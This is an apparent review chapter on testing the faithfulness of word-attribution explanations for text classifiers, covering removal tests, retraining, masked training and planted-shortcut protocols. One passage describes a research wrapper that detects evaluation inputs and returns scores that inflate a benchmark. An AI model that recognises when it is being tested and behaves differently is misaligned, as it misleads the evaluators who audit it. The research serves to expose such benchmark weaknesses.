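A removal test scores a group of words by how much the output changes without them, which is itself a way of attributing importance to words. If the group is a single word and the removal operator is deletion, the test is leave-one-out attribution. Ju and colleagues argue that using such a test to judge another attribution method measures how closely the two methods agree, not how faithful either is.

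To show the consequences, they compared leave-one-out with two other methods on a BERT classifier of film-review sentences. Marg replaces each word with alternatives that BERT predicts as likely in that position and averages over them. HEDGE scores spans of text by replacing everything else with padding, a meaningless filler token, and measuring how far the prediction is from changing.

Ju and colleagues took one metric from the HEDGE paper and another from the Marg paper, then swapped their removal operators. HEDGE's metric is the average drop in the model's probability after the evaluator alters the top-ranked words, and higher is better. Marg's is the area under the probability curve as the evaluator alters the words one at a time, and lower is better. Both original papers altered 20% of the words.

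| Metric | Leave-one-out | Marg | HEDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop, deleting words (higher is better) | **0.541** | 0.477 | 0.466 |
| Drop, substituting words (higher is better) | 0.378 | **0.391** | 0.324 |
| Area, deleting words (lower is better) | **0.526** | 0.588 | 0.638 |
| Area, substituting words (lower is better) | 0.666 | **0.617** | 0.702 |
| First padding score (higher is better) | 0.935 | 0.928 | **0.978** |
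| Second padding score (higher is better) | 0.896 | 0.874 | **0.984** |

On both metrics, the winning method is the one that removes words the same way the test does. Leave-one-out wins when words are deleted, and Marg wins when they are substituted. The winner therefore depends on the removal operator rather than the metric's formula. HEDGE came last in all four tests, even on the metric from its own paper. Ju and colleagues then built two more metrics to suit HEDGE, and it won on both.

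The evidence on HEDGE is weaker than the evidence on leave-one-out and Marg, whose ranking reversed when only the removal operator changed. The padding metrics also change which words are removed, because they pad the words that the explanation ranks as unimportant. This makes them closer to sufficiency than to comprehensiveness, so HEDGE's win may have more to do with the switch from removing the important words to keeping them.

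Ju and colleagues conclude that evaluators shouldn't use these tests to rank attribution methods, because nobody can say which way of altering the text is the faithful one. Liu and colleagues found much the same bias but conclude that evaluators can use such a test if they state its definition of faithfulness. On their view, evaluators can claim that leave-one-out is best at finding words whose deletion lowers the output, but to claim that it is the most faithful method, they must also argue for that definition.

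### Searching for the best-scoring explanation

Zhou and Shah ask why, if a metric defines a good explanation, anyone should use LIME or SHAP and hope for a high score instead of searching directly for the explanation that scores highest. They call a metric solvable if such a search is possible.

Removal metrics are solvable, meaning that an attribution method can search for the explanation that scores best. This is possible because the metrics use only the model, the input and the explanation, and the method already has access to the model and the input. A classifier can't search for the answers that maximise its test accuracy, because the test's labels are hidden from it.

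No search is necessary for two metrics, because Zhou and Shah prove that leave-one-out already gives the best possible score on both. One metric is the share of predictions that change when the evaluator removes the top-ranked word. The other is the rank correlation between the words' scores and the drops in the predicted class's probability when the evaluator removes each word separately. Leave-one-out scores are those drops, so the correlation is 1. The top-ranked word is the one whose removal causes the largest drop, so removing it is most likely to change the prediction. This claim about the top-ranked word is strictly true only with two classes. With three or more, removing another word might lower the predicted class's probability less but raise a single rival's probability more.

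An evaluator who accepted either metric as the measure of quality would have no reason to use anything but leave-one-out. Zhou and Shah reply that the metric based on the top word is too narrow because it misses words that can substitute for each other. Averaging comprehensiveness over every number of removed words avoids this. In the "great superb film" example, the drops for one and two words add up to 0.48 for the ranking with "superb" first and to 0.22 for leave-one-out's ranking. Removing all three words has the same effect under every ranking, so the ranking with "superb" first has the better average.

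The sentences in Zhou and Shah's test set average 19 words, too many to try every possible ranking. They instead look for the best ranking with beam search, which builds rankings from the top down and keeps only the best few partial rankings at each step. Beam search works here because the metric is a sum, and each term depends only on which words the ranking has placed at the top so far.

Suppose the search keeps one partial ranking at a time and maximises comprehensiveness for "great superb film". It picks "film" first, because removing it causes the largest single drop, 0.10, and ends up with the same ranking as leave-one-out. If it keeps two partial rankings, it retains both "film" and "superb". Adding "great" after "superb" brings the running total to 0.48, so the search finds the best ranking. Zhou and Shah maximise comprehensiveness minus sufficiency. With that objective, keeping one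 partial ranking is enough in this example, because "film" alone preserves so little of the model's confidence.

On a RoBERTa model that classifies film-review sentences, the search reached 0.720 on this combined score, against 0.649 for LIME and 0.006 for random scores. It kept 100 partial rankings and took 4.37 seconds per explanation, slightly less than LIME's 4.75. When it kept only one, it reached 0.697 in 0.38 seconds.

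An earlier study suggests that the search isn't always so easy. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared four search methods with LIME, integrated gradients and others on six text datasets, giving each method a controlled amount of computation. Only Parallel Local Search consistently outperformed random search. It beat the second-best method by up to 5.4 percentage points on sufficiency and 17 on comprehensiveness.

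Hase and colleagues also allow a separate set of words for each size, whereas Zhou and Shah require a single ranking. In the three-word example, the one-word set could be "film" and the two-word set "great" and "superb", which gives the best drop at both sizes. No single ranking can do this, so the form of the explanation is also part of the definition.

### Whether optimising the score ruins it

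The main worry about searching for high-scoring explanations is that they might exploit the formula without identifying the words the model relied on. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah tested for this in several ways, starting with metrics that the search hadn't optimised.

| Method | Comprehensiveness minus sufficiency (higher is better) | Predictions changed by removing the top word (higher is better) | Share of words removed before the prediction changes (lower is better) | Correlation with single-word drops (higher is better) |
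|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | **0.720** | 25.0% | **25.2%** | 0.438 |
| LIME | 0.649 | 25.5% | 28.1% | 0.527 |
| SHAP | 0.578 | 23.0% | 36.1% | 0.369 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.481 | 16.9% | 39.6% | 0.369 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.469 | **26.4%** | 40.6% | **1.000** |
| Gradient | 0.218 | 10.5% | 54.5% | 0.162 |
| Random | 0.006 | 3.4% | 72.3% | 0.004 |

The search did well on the other metrics, although leave-one-out scored best on the two that it solves by definition. Zhou and Shah also tried a fourth metric, the correlation between the model's confidence and the number of words put back into an empty text, from least important to most. Random scores did best on this metric, which Zhou and Shah attribute to a fault in the metric itself. By convention, words that count against the prediction rank below words that have no effect. With a good explanation, the opposing words are therefore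 put back first, so the model's confidence falls before it rises, which lowers the correlation.

Zhou and Shah next checked whether the search's score depended on accidents, such as a word that matters only in one particular fragment of the sentence. If it did, slightly shuffling the ranking should lower the score sharply. When they added random noise to each word's rank, the search's comprehensiveness fell a little faster than the other methods' but was still the highest at the greatest level of noise. They also compared each word's score with people's ratings of how positive the word is, and the search came second to LIME. That comparison bears on faithfulness only if the model relies on the words people find positive or negative, an assumption they acknowledge.

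These checks give reasonable evidence that the search doesn't produce nonsense. But they cover only one model and one dataset of short sentences, and the metrics in the table all measure the effect of removing words. An explanation could score well on all of these metrics because of a flaw shared by removal tests, such as the unnatural inputs they create.

Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, show how badly a benchmark can fail when someone optimises the model instead of the explanation. They put a wrapper around a BERT classifier of film reviews. A second BERT model classifies each input as an ordinary review, the highlighted words alone, or a review with the highlighted words missing. Ordinary reviews go to the original classifier. For the other inputs, the wrapper returns a confidence in the class that the classifier originally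 predicted, which is 1 if the input contains only the highlighted words and 0 if they are missing.

The wrapper did not change the classifier's task score and typically produced the same explanations for ordinary reviews. But comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89 for attention weights, and from 0.01 to 0.65 for words highlighted at random, well above LIME's 0.38 on the unwrapped classifier.

The wrapped model does lose confidence without the highlighted words, so these scores are correct under a definition that concerns only texts with missing words. But they no longer measure how the model handles ordinary reviews, which is what a user would want to know. This doesn't contradict Zhou and Shah, who kept the model fixed and changed only the explanation. It does mean that evaluators can't safely use comprehensiveness to compare models whose developers might have trained them to score well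 on it.

Zhou and Shah point out that just as any solvable metric yields a method, any method yields a metric. The metric scores each explanation by how close it is to the one the method would have produced. The method always comes first on that metric, so winning on a metric proves nothing unless there is an independent reason to care about that metric.

For this reason they think researchers should judge explanations by "demonstrable utility". Giving people an explanation should measurably help them with a practical task, such as finding a spurious correlation or auditing a model for fairness. This test doesn't depend on a formula for importance. Zhou and Shah admit that recent studies cast doubt on whether explanations help with these tasks at all. Utility also can't replace faithfulness when the purpose is to find out how the model works, as Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary heat map showed.

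### Whether the definition suits the purpose

A definition stated in advance makes a claim of faithfulness specific enough to check. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), for example, defines an attribution as faithful with respect to a named model, a family of interventions and a tolerance. The scores must predict the effect of those interventions to within the tolerance, and the interventions must produce the kind of inputs the model was trained on. Two evaluators who agree on all of this should reach the same verdict unless one of them has made a mistake.

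The definition can't establish that those were the right interventions to choose. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the choice depends on what the explanation means. If an explanation highlights "great" and "superb", it might mean that the prediction depends on those words or that those words are enough to support it. Comprehensiveness tests the first meaning and sufficiency tests the second, but the highlighting doesn't show which one is intended.

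Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published metrics in a common form to find the choices that each one leaves open. The form has three parts: which altered inputs to compare with the original, what kind of response counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. (For generated text, the evaluator must also specify which part of the output to explain.) They conclude that the metrics all judge accuracy against the model's behaviour, and that the remaining choices must be based on the explanation's purpose.

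They test this on credit decisions. In the United States, a lender that rejects an application must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing these reasons with a version of Shapley averaging. Their method compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference between their scores among factors such as credit history.

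The purpose of the notice helps determine which reference profile to use. The researchers' illustration uses a strong applicant, at the 75th percentile on every measure. Shanklin and colleagues favour someone who only just qualifies, because the notice should explain why the applicant was rejected instead of approved and help them see where the application fell short. One of the regulator's examples similarly compares a rejected applicant with applicants at or slightly above the passing score.

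The purpose gives less guidance on factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but only when both are present. Missed payments add 3 and recent credit enquiries add 2.5, each independently. Shapley averaging splits the 4 equally, giving each of the combined factors 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either of the combined factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the lender's record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

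Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would fix this case but fail in another. If the penalty applies when either factor is present, correcting one changes nothing while the other remains, so both would score zero. Similarly, "great" and "superb" had little measured effect when the evaluator removed them one at a time. Shanklin and colleagues don't propose a rule that handles both cases. They say that a lender using Shapley averaging should have to explain why dividing credit among factors is the right way to choose which reasons to disclose.

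Sometimes the purpose requires information that no test of the model's behaviour can provide. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a disease from blood pressure and age. Suppose the disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and blood pressure normally rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood-pressure reading. Removing age makes its predictions worse, so an explanation that marks age as important will pass a removal test.

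A developer who wants to know which inputs the model needs can rely on that explanation. A doctor might wrongly conclude from it that older patients are more likely to have the disease. A regulator looking for discrimination in a hiring model could make a similar mistake, since a model may use a protected characteristic to cancel out its effect on some other measure. To distinguish this from discrimination, the regulator needs to know how the variables are related in the data, as well as how the model responds to them.

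Haufe and colleagues want researchers to first find out what an explanation's users need to know, then write a formal definition and design a method for it. They concede that researchers have no ready formal way to check whether the definition captures those needs, so they recommend drafting it with the people who will use the explanations.

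## How to run tests that remove words from the input

An evaluator who defines importance as the effect of removing words must also choose how to remove them, how many to remove, and which change in the output to measure. Madsen's slides, *New faithfulness-Centric Interpretability Paradigms for Natural Language Processing*, use the example "The movie was great. I really liked it." A classifier rates it positive with 94% confidence. Replacing "The" with a mask token, a symbol that stands for a missing word, lowers the confidence to 90%, while replacing "movie" lowers it to 40%.

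Both words have an effect if the test measures probability, but only "movie" does if it counts changed decisions. The large drop from removing "movie" is odd because "great" and "liked" are still there, and "movie" says nothing about whether the reviewer enjoyed the film. The drop alone doesn't show whether the classifier relies on the word or was affected by the gap left in the sentence.

### Choosing the operator, the amount and the measure

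Hase and colleagues compared five removal operators in 2021:

- deleting the word, which shortens the text
- replacing it with a mask token
- setting its vector to zero
- blocking attention to it, so that the other words can't draw on it
- filling the gap with plausible words from a language model and averaging the predictions

Researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on film-review sentences and on SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. They then removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measured accuracy. Every removal operator removed the same words, so any difference in accuracy between operators came from the operators themselves.

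Mask tokens and blocked attention did the least damage. The largest gap between the better of the two and the third-best method ranged from 1.6 to 5.5 percentage points across models and datasets. Zero vectors were up to 10.45 points worse than mask tokens for BERT on film reviews, and substitute words were regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method. Hase and colleagues therefore recommend mask tokens or blocked attention for models with ordinary training.

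Accuracy only indirectly indicates how unfamiliar an input is. Sentences with plausible substitutes look more like real text than sentences full of mask tokens, yet substitutes did badly on accuracy. They may add misleading evidence, as replacing "superb" with "dull" would. An operator can therefore distort a test by adding new information as well as by producing strange sentences.

Deleting words changes the length of the text, which a model can use as a clue. For this reason, Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021) used mask tokens instead in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*.

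The evaluator should also decide which parts of the input to leave alone. Hase and colleagues never removed the question in question-answering tasks, because it specifies what to do with the document. The text left in place limits how far performance can fall. In SNLI, Madsen and colleagues masked words in only one of the two sentences. Even when they masked that whole sentence, their classifiers scored 67% and 71%, about twice the 34% from always guessing the most common answer.

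A curve showing performance as more words are removed is more informative than a result at a single cut-off. Madsen and colleagues measured performance at 10% intervals and found that the largest drop usually came in the first 10% or 20%. After that, the rankings were mostly noise. A test at 50% alone would mix the informative part of the ranking with the rest. An average over the whole range would do the same, which is a reason to publish the curve alongside the average.

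A test can measure how much removing words changes the model's predicted probability or how often it changes the model's decision. Counting changed decisions suits someone disputing a decision, who may care only about what would reverse it. Measuring probability also detects smaller effects, which is useful when a model is so confident that removing a few words may never change its answer.

### Why a drop in confidence is ambiguous

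Inputs unlike those a model was trained on, such as sentences with many words removed, are called out-of-distribution. Hooker and colleagues argued in 2019 that when a model performs worse on such inputs, it is unclear whether the cause is the missing information or the unfamiliar form.

Hase and colleagues think this argument needs strengthening. They reply that, for one trained model, the evaluator clearly caused the drop by replacing some words. Asking what the model would have done if masked sentences had been familiar means asking about a different model, with different training.

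One argument is that people expect an explanation to show how the model learned to treat a word as evidence. Suppose a developer trains BERT to classify single words from a sentiment dictionary, and an evaluator then scores each word by replacing it with a mask token. The mask token never appeared in that training, so the model's output for it depends largely on the random starting values and the training settings.

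Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask token 0.50 and the other 0.90. If the score for "superb" is the drop in probability when the mask token replaces it, the score is 0.45 in the first run and 0.05 in the second, although both models treat the word identically. The difference comes entirely from the output for the mask token, which no training example shaped. A test that uses the mask token has the same flaw, so its results can mislead even when the evaluator measures the drop correctly.

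### Retraining the model after removing words

Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They designed it for images, where it replaces important pixels with grey. Madsen and colleagues adapted it to text as follows:

1. Train a model, and use the attribution method to score the words in every training and test text.
2. Mask the top 10% of words in each text.
3. Train a new model on the masked training texts and measure its performance on the masked test texts.
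4. Repeat with the top 20%, 30% and so on up to 90%.
5. Do the same with randomly chosen words and compare the two curves.

The new model was trained on masked text, so unfamiliarity with masking no longer explains a poor result. If performance is worse than after random masking, the top-ranked words carried information that the remaining words couldn't replace.

If performance doesn't drop, the test is inconclusive. For example, a model may rely on "great" in "The movie is great. I really liked it." A faithful explanation would rank that word first. But after the evaluator masks it, a new model trained on the masked text can learn to use "liked" instead and perform just as well.

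Madsen and colleagues' solution, Recursive ROAR, recalculates the scores after each round using the newly trained model. Once "great" is gone and the new model relies on "liked", a faithful method should rank "liked" near the top, and the next round removes it. They tested Recursive ROAR on artificial data with sixteen numbers per example, four of which carried the same signal. Unlike plain ROAR, it matched the best possible order of removal. On long, repetitive medical records used to detect diabetes, gradient scores passed only the recursive version of the test.

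Step size still matters, because large steps leave some redundant words in place and so understate how well a method works. On the diabetes records, masking the 10% of tokens that integrated gradients ranked highest removed about 51 tokens at once and lowered RoBERTa's score to 65%. When Madsen and colleagues removed one token per round, removing ten lowered the score to 55%.

To summarise a curve, Madsen and colleagues divide the area between the random curve and the method's curve by the largest area possible, which is what a method would get if it wiped out the model's performance immediately. A result of 100% is perfect, and zero is no better than random. Some of their results, for an LSTM with attention and for RoBERTa, were:

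| Dataset and model | Attention | Gradient | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, LSTM | 29.8% | 3.1% | 28.4% | 32.5% |
| Film reviews, RoBERTa | not tested | 25.4% | 16.9% | 35.1% |
| SNLI, LSTM | 36.5% | 18.7% | −10.7% | −13.9% |
| SNLI, RoBERTa | not tested | 50.7% | 41.0% | 56.7% |
| Artificial stories, LSTM | 77.7% | 73.0% | 53.9% | 25.9% |
| Artificial stories, RoBERTa | not tested | 34.0% | 22.4% | −27.9% |

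On SNLI, integrated gradients was the best method for RoBERTa but worse than random for the LSTM. It was also worse than random for RoBERTa on the artificial stories, where plain gradients did well with roughly a fiftieth of the computation. Madsen and colleagues conclude that no method can be recommended in general, so evaluators should test methods on the task and model they care about. The models are old, but no later work gives a reason to expect a method's results on one model to carry over to another.

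Retraining causes another problem, which Madsen and colleagues call class leakage. They calculate importance for the correct label, because masking the words behind a wrong answer would improve performance. But suppose the method marks "bad" as important in negative reviews and the evaluator masks it there. The word then remains only in positive reviews, in phrases such as "not bad at all", so the new model can learn that "bad" indicates a positive review. On the artificial stories, RoBERTa's performance rose slightly at 60% masking, probably for this reason. Madsen and colleagues argue that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but cannot make it look more faithful.

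The method also takes a lot of computation. With nine cut-offs and five random seeds, it requires training 45 new models for each attribution method on each dataset. This was manageable in 2021 with BERT-sized models and fast attribution methods, but Madsen and colleagues already considered it infeasible for SHAP and difficult for large language models.

### The objection that retraining tests a different model

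Retraining produces different models from the one the evaluator set out to explain. Suppose a deployed classifier uses "great" and ignores "liked". A model retrained without "great" may learn to use "liked", but this shows only what such a model can learn from the data, not how the deployed classifier reached its decision.

Madsen and colleagues accept the objection. They say that Recursive ROAR measures how faithful a method is for a type of model on a given task, and that the spread over several training runs indicates what to expect from any one model. That is enough for a developer choosing an attribution method, but it doesn't help someone check the explanation of a single decision. Hase and colleagues object that ROAR can only judge many explanations together.

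Hase and colleagues discuss another approach, EVAL-X, which trains a separate model on masked inputs and uses it only for evaluation. This avoids retraining at every cut-off, but the evaluation model may rely on different words than the task model does.

Both approaches leave the original model untrained on masked text. The alternative is to train it to handle both complete and masked texts, then deploy, explain and test that same model.

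### Training the model on masked text

Hase and colleagues add a second copy of every text to each training batch. The copy keeps a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the words and has the same label as the original, so the model learns what to predict when most of a text is missing.

Average accuracy on complete texts fell by 0.7 percentage points across six datasets. Accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between removal operators almost disappeared. The largest remaining difference was 2.23 points, between blocked attention and zero vectors with 80% of the words removed.

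The change in training also altered which explanations looked good. These are sufficiency scores on SNLI in percentage points, where lower is better:

| Method | Model with ordinary training | Model trained on masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel Local Search | −1.65 | 14.16 |
| Anchors | 11.93 | 30.96 |
| Gradient Search | 17.55 | 33.98 |
| LIME | 20.00 | 27.08 |
| Integrated gradients | 43.76 | 32.91 |

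Anchors looks for a set of words that almost always produces the same prediction whatever the other words are, and Gradient Search uses gradients to look for the best-scoring set. Both beat LIME on the ordinary model and lost to it on the model trained with masks. Parallel Local Search came first on both. Because the two models differ, the explanations changed as well as the test. Still, an evaluator who used only the ordinary model would have ranked Anchors well above LIME, and that order reversed on the model trained with masks.

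Most scores were worse after masked training. With random search, comprehensiveness fell on every dataset, by up to 24.16 points. Hase and colleagues explain that it is easier to find a set of words that pushes an ordinary model's confidence to 0 or 1, because the model has never learned to handle text with words removed. They warn against preferring ordinary models just because they seem easier to explain. They also concede that random starting values may still affect the scores after masked training.

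Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, developed this approach further. RoBERTa and similar models learn to fill in masked words during their initial training, but usually with only about 15% of the words masked, and they may forget the mask token when developers later train them for a specific task. A removal test can mask anything from none of the text to all of it. The new procedure has three steps:

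1. Train the model for its task with half of each batch intact. For every text in the other half, choose a masking rate at random between 0% and 100%, and mask that share of the words.
2. Check that the masked test texts are familiar. Run randomly masked validation texts through the model and record the values inside it. Then run the texts masked according to the explanation, and calculate how unusual their internal values are.
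3. Mask the top-ranked words, for example 10% of the text, recalculate the scores, mask the next 10%, and continue until no words are left. The explanation counts as faithful if performance falls below the level for random masking.

The second step is needed because the training masks random words, whereas the test masks words selected using the explanation. Random masking will rarely, for example, remove every word of praise from a review and leave everything else. If the check finds that the masked texts are unusual, the evaluator shouldn't trust the result. If it finds no difference, the evaluator can be more confident in the result but not certain, since a statistical test can miss a real difference.

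Madsen and colleagues tested the procedure on 16 classification datasets with nine attribution methods. Methods that mask words became consistently more faithful and generally beat gradient methods. Part of that advantage may come from removing words the same way the test does. But the procedure should also make masking methods more faithful because their attribution scores no longer depend on how the model responds to unfamiliar text.

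This procedure needs only one round of training, and it can test a single explanation of the model that people actually use. However, the developer has to plan for it. An outside evaluator who receives a finished model can't use the procedure without creating a different model, and then the objection to ROAR applies again. Madsen and colleagues demonstrated it only on masked language models, though they suspect it would work for any language model with enough capacity.

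### Controlling how much text each method keeps

In 2024, Zhao and Shan proposed a softer removal test for decoder-only models, such as Llama and Mistral, which generate text one token at a time. The test treats each word's score, from 0 to 1, as the probability of keeping that word. If a word scores 0.8, its vector is kept in about 80% of random trials and is replaced with zeros in the rest.

The test then measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token have moved, using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. Write D₀ for the distance when all the vectors are zero, D for the distance when high-scoring words tend to stay, and D′ for the distance when high-scoring words tend to go. Then:

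soft sufficiency = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

soft comprehensiveness = D′ / D₀

Higher is better for both, unlike ordinary sufficiency.

Huang and Chan (2026) point out in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* that a method can improve its soft sufficiency by giving every word a high score. The test then keeps more of the text, so the model's output stays closer to its original output.

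Their solution is to raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π. The test then keeps the same expected share of the words for every method. Suppose method A scores three words 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04, while method B scores them 0.90, 0.50 and 0.20. The original test keeps 1.1 words on average for A and 1.6 for B. If the target is B's average of 0.53, B's scores stay as they are and A's are raised to the power 0.5, which makes them the same as B's. The original test would have found a difference between two explanations that differ only in scale.

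Huang and Chan repeat the calculation for targets from 0.05 to 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve as the final score. The next table shows the effect on soft sufficiency for IMDB film reviews. The original scores are for Llama, and the last column gives each method's new ranks among these eight on Llama and Mistral, in no particular order.

| Method | Original score | Average words kept | New rank on the two models |
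|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.138 | 62 | 3 and 5 |
| Random scores | 0.132 | 80 | 8 and 8 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.089 | 18 | 4 and 7 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.087 | 20 | 5 and 4 |
| Gradient | 0.087 | 21 | 7 and 6 |
| Gradient times input | 0.086 | 19 | 6 and 3 |
| Attention | 0.052 | 17 | 1 and 2 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.032 | 8 | 2 and 1 |

Under the original metric, random scores came second because they kept the most words. With the number of words kept controlled, random scores came last, and attention and Value Zeroing rose from the bottom to the first two places. This is strong evidence that the original ranking mostly reflected how much text each method kept.

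The evidence for Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own attribution method, is weaker. It had the best average soft comprehensiveness on both models, but on one its lead came entirely from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions where scores ran as high as 2.4. Without BoolQ it would have ranked fourth of the nine methods. On the other model it led by 0.520 to 0.517, and random scores beat every attribution method on single film-review sentences. Huang and Chan also picked the number of model layers that gave Grad-ELLM the best score, but ran most of the competing methods with default settings.

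Huang and Chan's test leaves two problems open. Attribution methods beat random scores only when the test kept more than about half of the words, and Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need context or because the methods rank the top words in the wrong order. Controlling the amount of text makes the comparison between methods fairer, but every trial still sets whole word vectors to zero, so the inputs may be as unfamiliar to the models as before.

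A drop can also occur indirectly, because removing a word makes the model redistribute its attention over the remaining words, which may change the output even if the removed word contributed little itself. Huang and Chan therefore offer a second version of the test that holds attention weights at their values for the complete text. In that version, Grad-ELLM ranked first for soft comprehensiveness on one model and seventh on the other. An evaluator who wants to know what happens when a word is absent should let attention change. Holding attention fixed measures only the information the word carried in the original run.

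### Agreement and validity

Removal tests can go wrong because the scores mispredict the effect of removing words or because the removal itself is unsuitable. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, by a team at Guide Labs, defines faithfulness with two requirements that guard against these problems. "Agreement" requires the scores to predict the effects of changes to within a tolerance, and "validity" requires training to have covered those changes. For masking, validity means that the model saw masked text during training.

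Guide Labs uses these conditions to argue that explanations added after ordinary training are unreliable. Gradient scores can fail the agreement condition because they measure the effect of a tiny change, while users usually want to know the effect of removing a word. Removal methods can fail the validity condition because zero vectors and arbitrary masks are unlike the inputs the model was trained on. Guide Labs then presents its own model, Steerling-8B, which is trained to reconstruct masked text and so meets the validity condition for masking by design.

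The team stands to benefit from that conclusion, and its argument shows only that ordinary training doesn't guarantee the two conditions, so a particular model might still satisfy them. An evaluator can check agreement on any model by removing words and comparing the results with the predictions, and can look for signs of invalidity with the familiarity check from Madsen and colleagues' procedure.

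Training a model on masked text also doesn't guarantee that its explanation scores will agree with a removal test. Steerling-8B scores a word by how much the output changes when a mask replaces it, so the scores automatically agree with the test for single words. They may still fail to predict the effect of removing several words together.

### When words depend on each other

A list of word scores gives each word one number and does not record how words combine. Adding up the scores correctly estimates the effect of removing several words only if each word's contribution does not depend on the rest of the text. This independence assumption often fails in ordinary language.

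Redundancy is one case, as in "great superb film", where the separate scores understated the joint effect of the two adjectives.

Negation causes a different error. Take an invented classifier with these probabilities for "positive":

| Words the model sees | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|
| not good | 0.10 |
| good | 0.90 |
| not | 0.40 |
| none | 0.50 |

Removing "not" raises the probability by 0.80, and removing "good" raises it by 0.30. If these effects were additive, removing both words would raise it by 1.10, to an impossible 1.20. Removing both actually raises it by 0.40.

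Shapley averaging gives scores that add up to the correct total, but it hides how the words interact. "Good" adds 0.40 when it comes first and subtracts 0.30 when it follows "not", so its average score is 0.05. "Not" gets −0.45. A reader would conclude that "good" hardly mattered, although its effect was large and changed direction depending on the other word.

Longer phrases have the same problem. Huang and Chan show a negative film review in which Grad-ELLM highlights the whole phrase "very little positive", while other methods tend to pick out "positive" or a neighbouring word. The full phrase makes more sense to a reader, but the highlighting doesn't show that "very little" reverses the meaning of "positive". To test whether the model treats it that way, the evaluator would have to remove "very little" and "positive" separately and together, and compare the three results.

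Recalculating the scores after each removal, as in Recursive ROAR, deals with some of these dependencies because each new set of scores reflects the earlier removals. However, it also changes what the test evaluates. A user normally sees only the first set of scores, calculated for the complete text, but the recursive test evaluates the whole series. A method can therefore pass even if that first set fails to identify a redundant word as important.

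Evaluators can also score units larger than single words. In *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026) score whole sentences of a prompt, on the grounds that a word on its own is ambiguous and a sentence expresses a complete thought. This keeps "not" and "good" together when they are in the same sentence. But one sentence can still repeat or cancel another, as when a prompt gives an instruction and later withdraws it, so evaluators should also test combinations of sentences.

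## Testing against evidence planted in the training data

In a removal test, the evaluator tries to infer from a model's behaviour which words it relied on. The evaluator can also choose those words in advance, by adding an artificial cue to the training data so that the model learns to depend on it. The evaluator then knows which words a faithful attribution method should rank first.

Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, developed a protocol for testing explanations of text classifiers against evidence planted in the training data. They begin with a sentence from a film review in which one attribution method gave the word "eastwood" the highest score, two gave it the lowest, and one put it in between. A developer who suspected that the classifier had learned to associate certain people's names with good or bad reviews couldn't tell from these scores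 whether it had. Sarpong and Commey consider the protocol important because it provides a known answer about what the model relies on, which human annotations can't do.

### The six steps

1. Choose the type of shortcut that the attribution method should be able to find.
2. Add synthetic examples containing the shortcut to a real dataset, and make a separate test set in which every text contains it.
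3. Train two models of the same design, one on the original data and one on the mixed data.
4. Check that the model trained on the mixed data uses the shortcut.
5. Use each attribution method to rank the words in the synthetic test texts.
6. Compare the top of each ranking with the planted words.

Bastings and colleagues tried three types of shortcut, using symbols that never appeared in the original data:

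- **Single token:** #0 means that the label is 0, and #1 means that it is 1.
- **Token in context:** #0 and #1 have these meanings only if another special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair:** both #0 and #1 are in the text, and whichever comes first gives the label.

The two-token shortcuts imitate patterns that models learn from real data. Earlier researchers found that BERT classifiers trained on IMDB reviews largely ignored the rest of a review that contained a rating such as "3 out of 10". The "3" means little without the "10", and the order of the two numbers matters.

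To make an ordered-pair example, Bastings and colleagues picked a random text, inserted the symbols in a random order at random positions, and changed the label to match the order. For instance, "a dull film with poor songs" could become "a #1 dull film with #0 poor songs", labelled positive. The synthetic examples made each dataset 20% larger. They didn't tune this figure, but wanted enough examples for the model to learn the shortcut without getting worse at its ordinary task. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted one of the tokens into some of the original texts without changing the labels, so that neither token would predict the label by itself.

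### Checking that the model uses the shortcut

Planting a pattern in the data doesn't guarantee that the model will learn it. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes the features that determine the label in the data from those that influence the model's prediction. Only the second kind can be used to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model, which is why the protocol includes the fourth step.

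Bastings and colleagues tested an LSTM and BERT on three datasets with three shortcuts each. The models trained on mixed data always got at least 99.7% of the synthetic test texts right, while those trained on the original data got 50% right, no better than guessing. Since the models differed only in their training data, those trained on mixed data must have been using the planted tokens. They also remained good at their ordinary task. Their accuracy on the original test texts fell by an average of no more than 0.6 percentage points on any dataset.

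Ordinary words might still have contributed to some predictions, because a review's sentiment often agrees with the label that the shortcut gives it. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with test texts in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and got very similar results.

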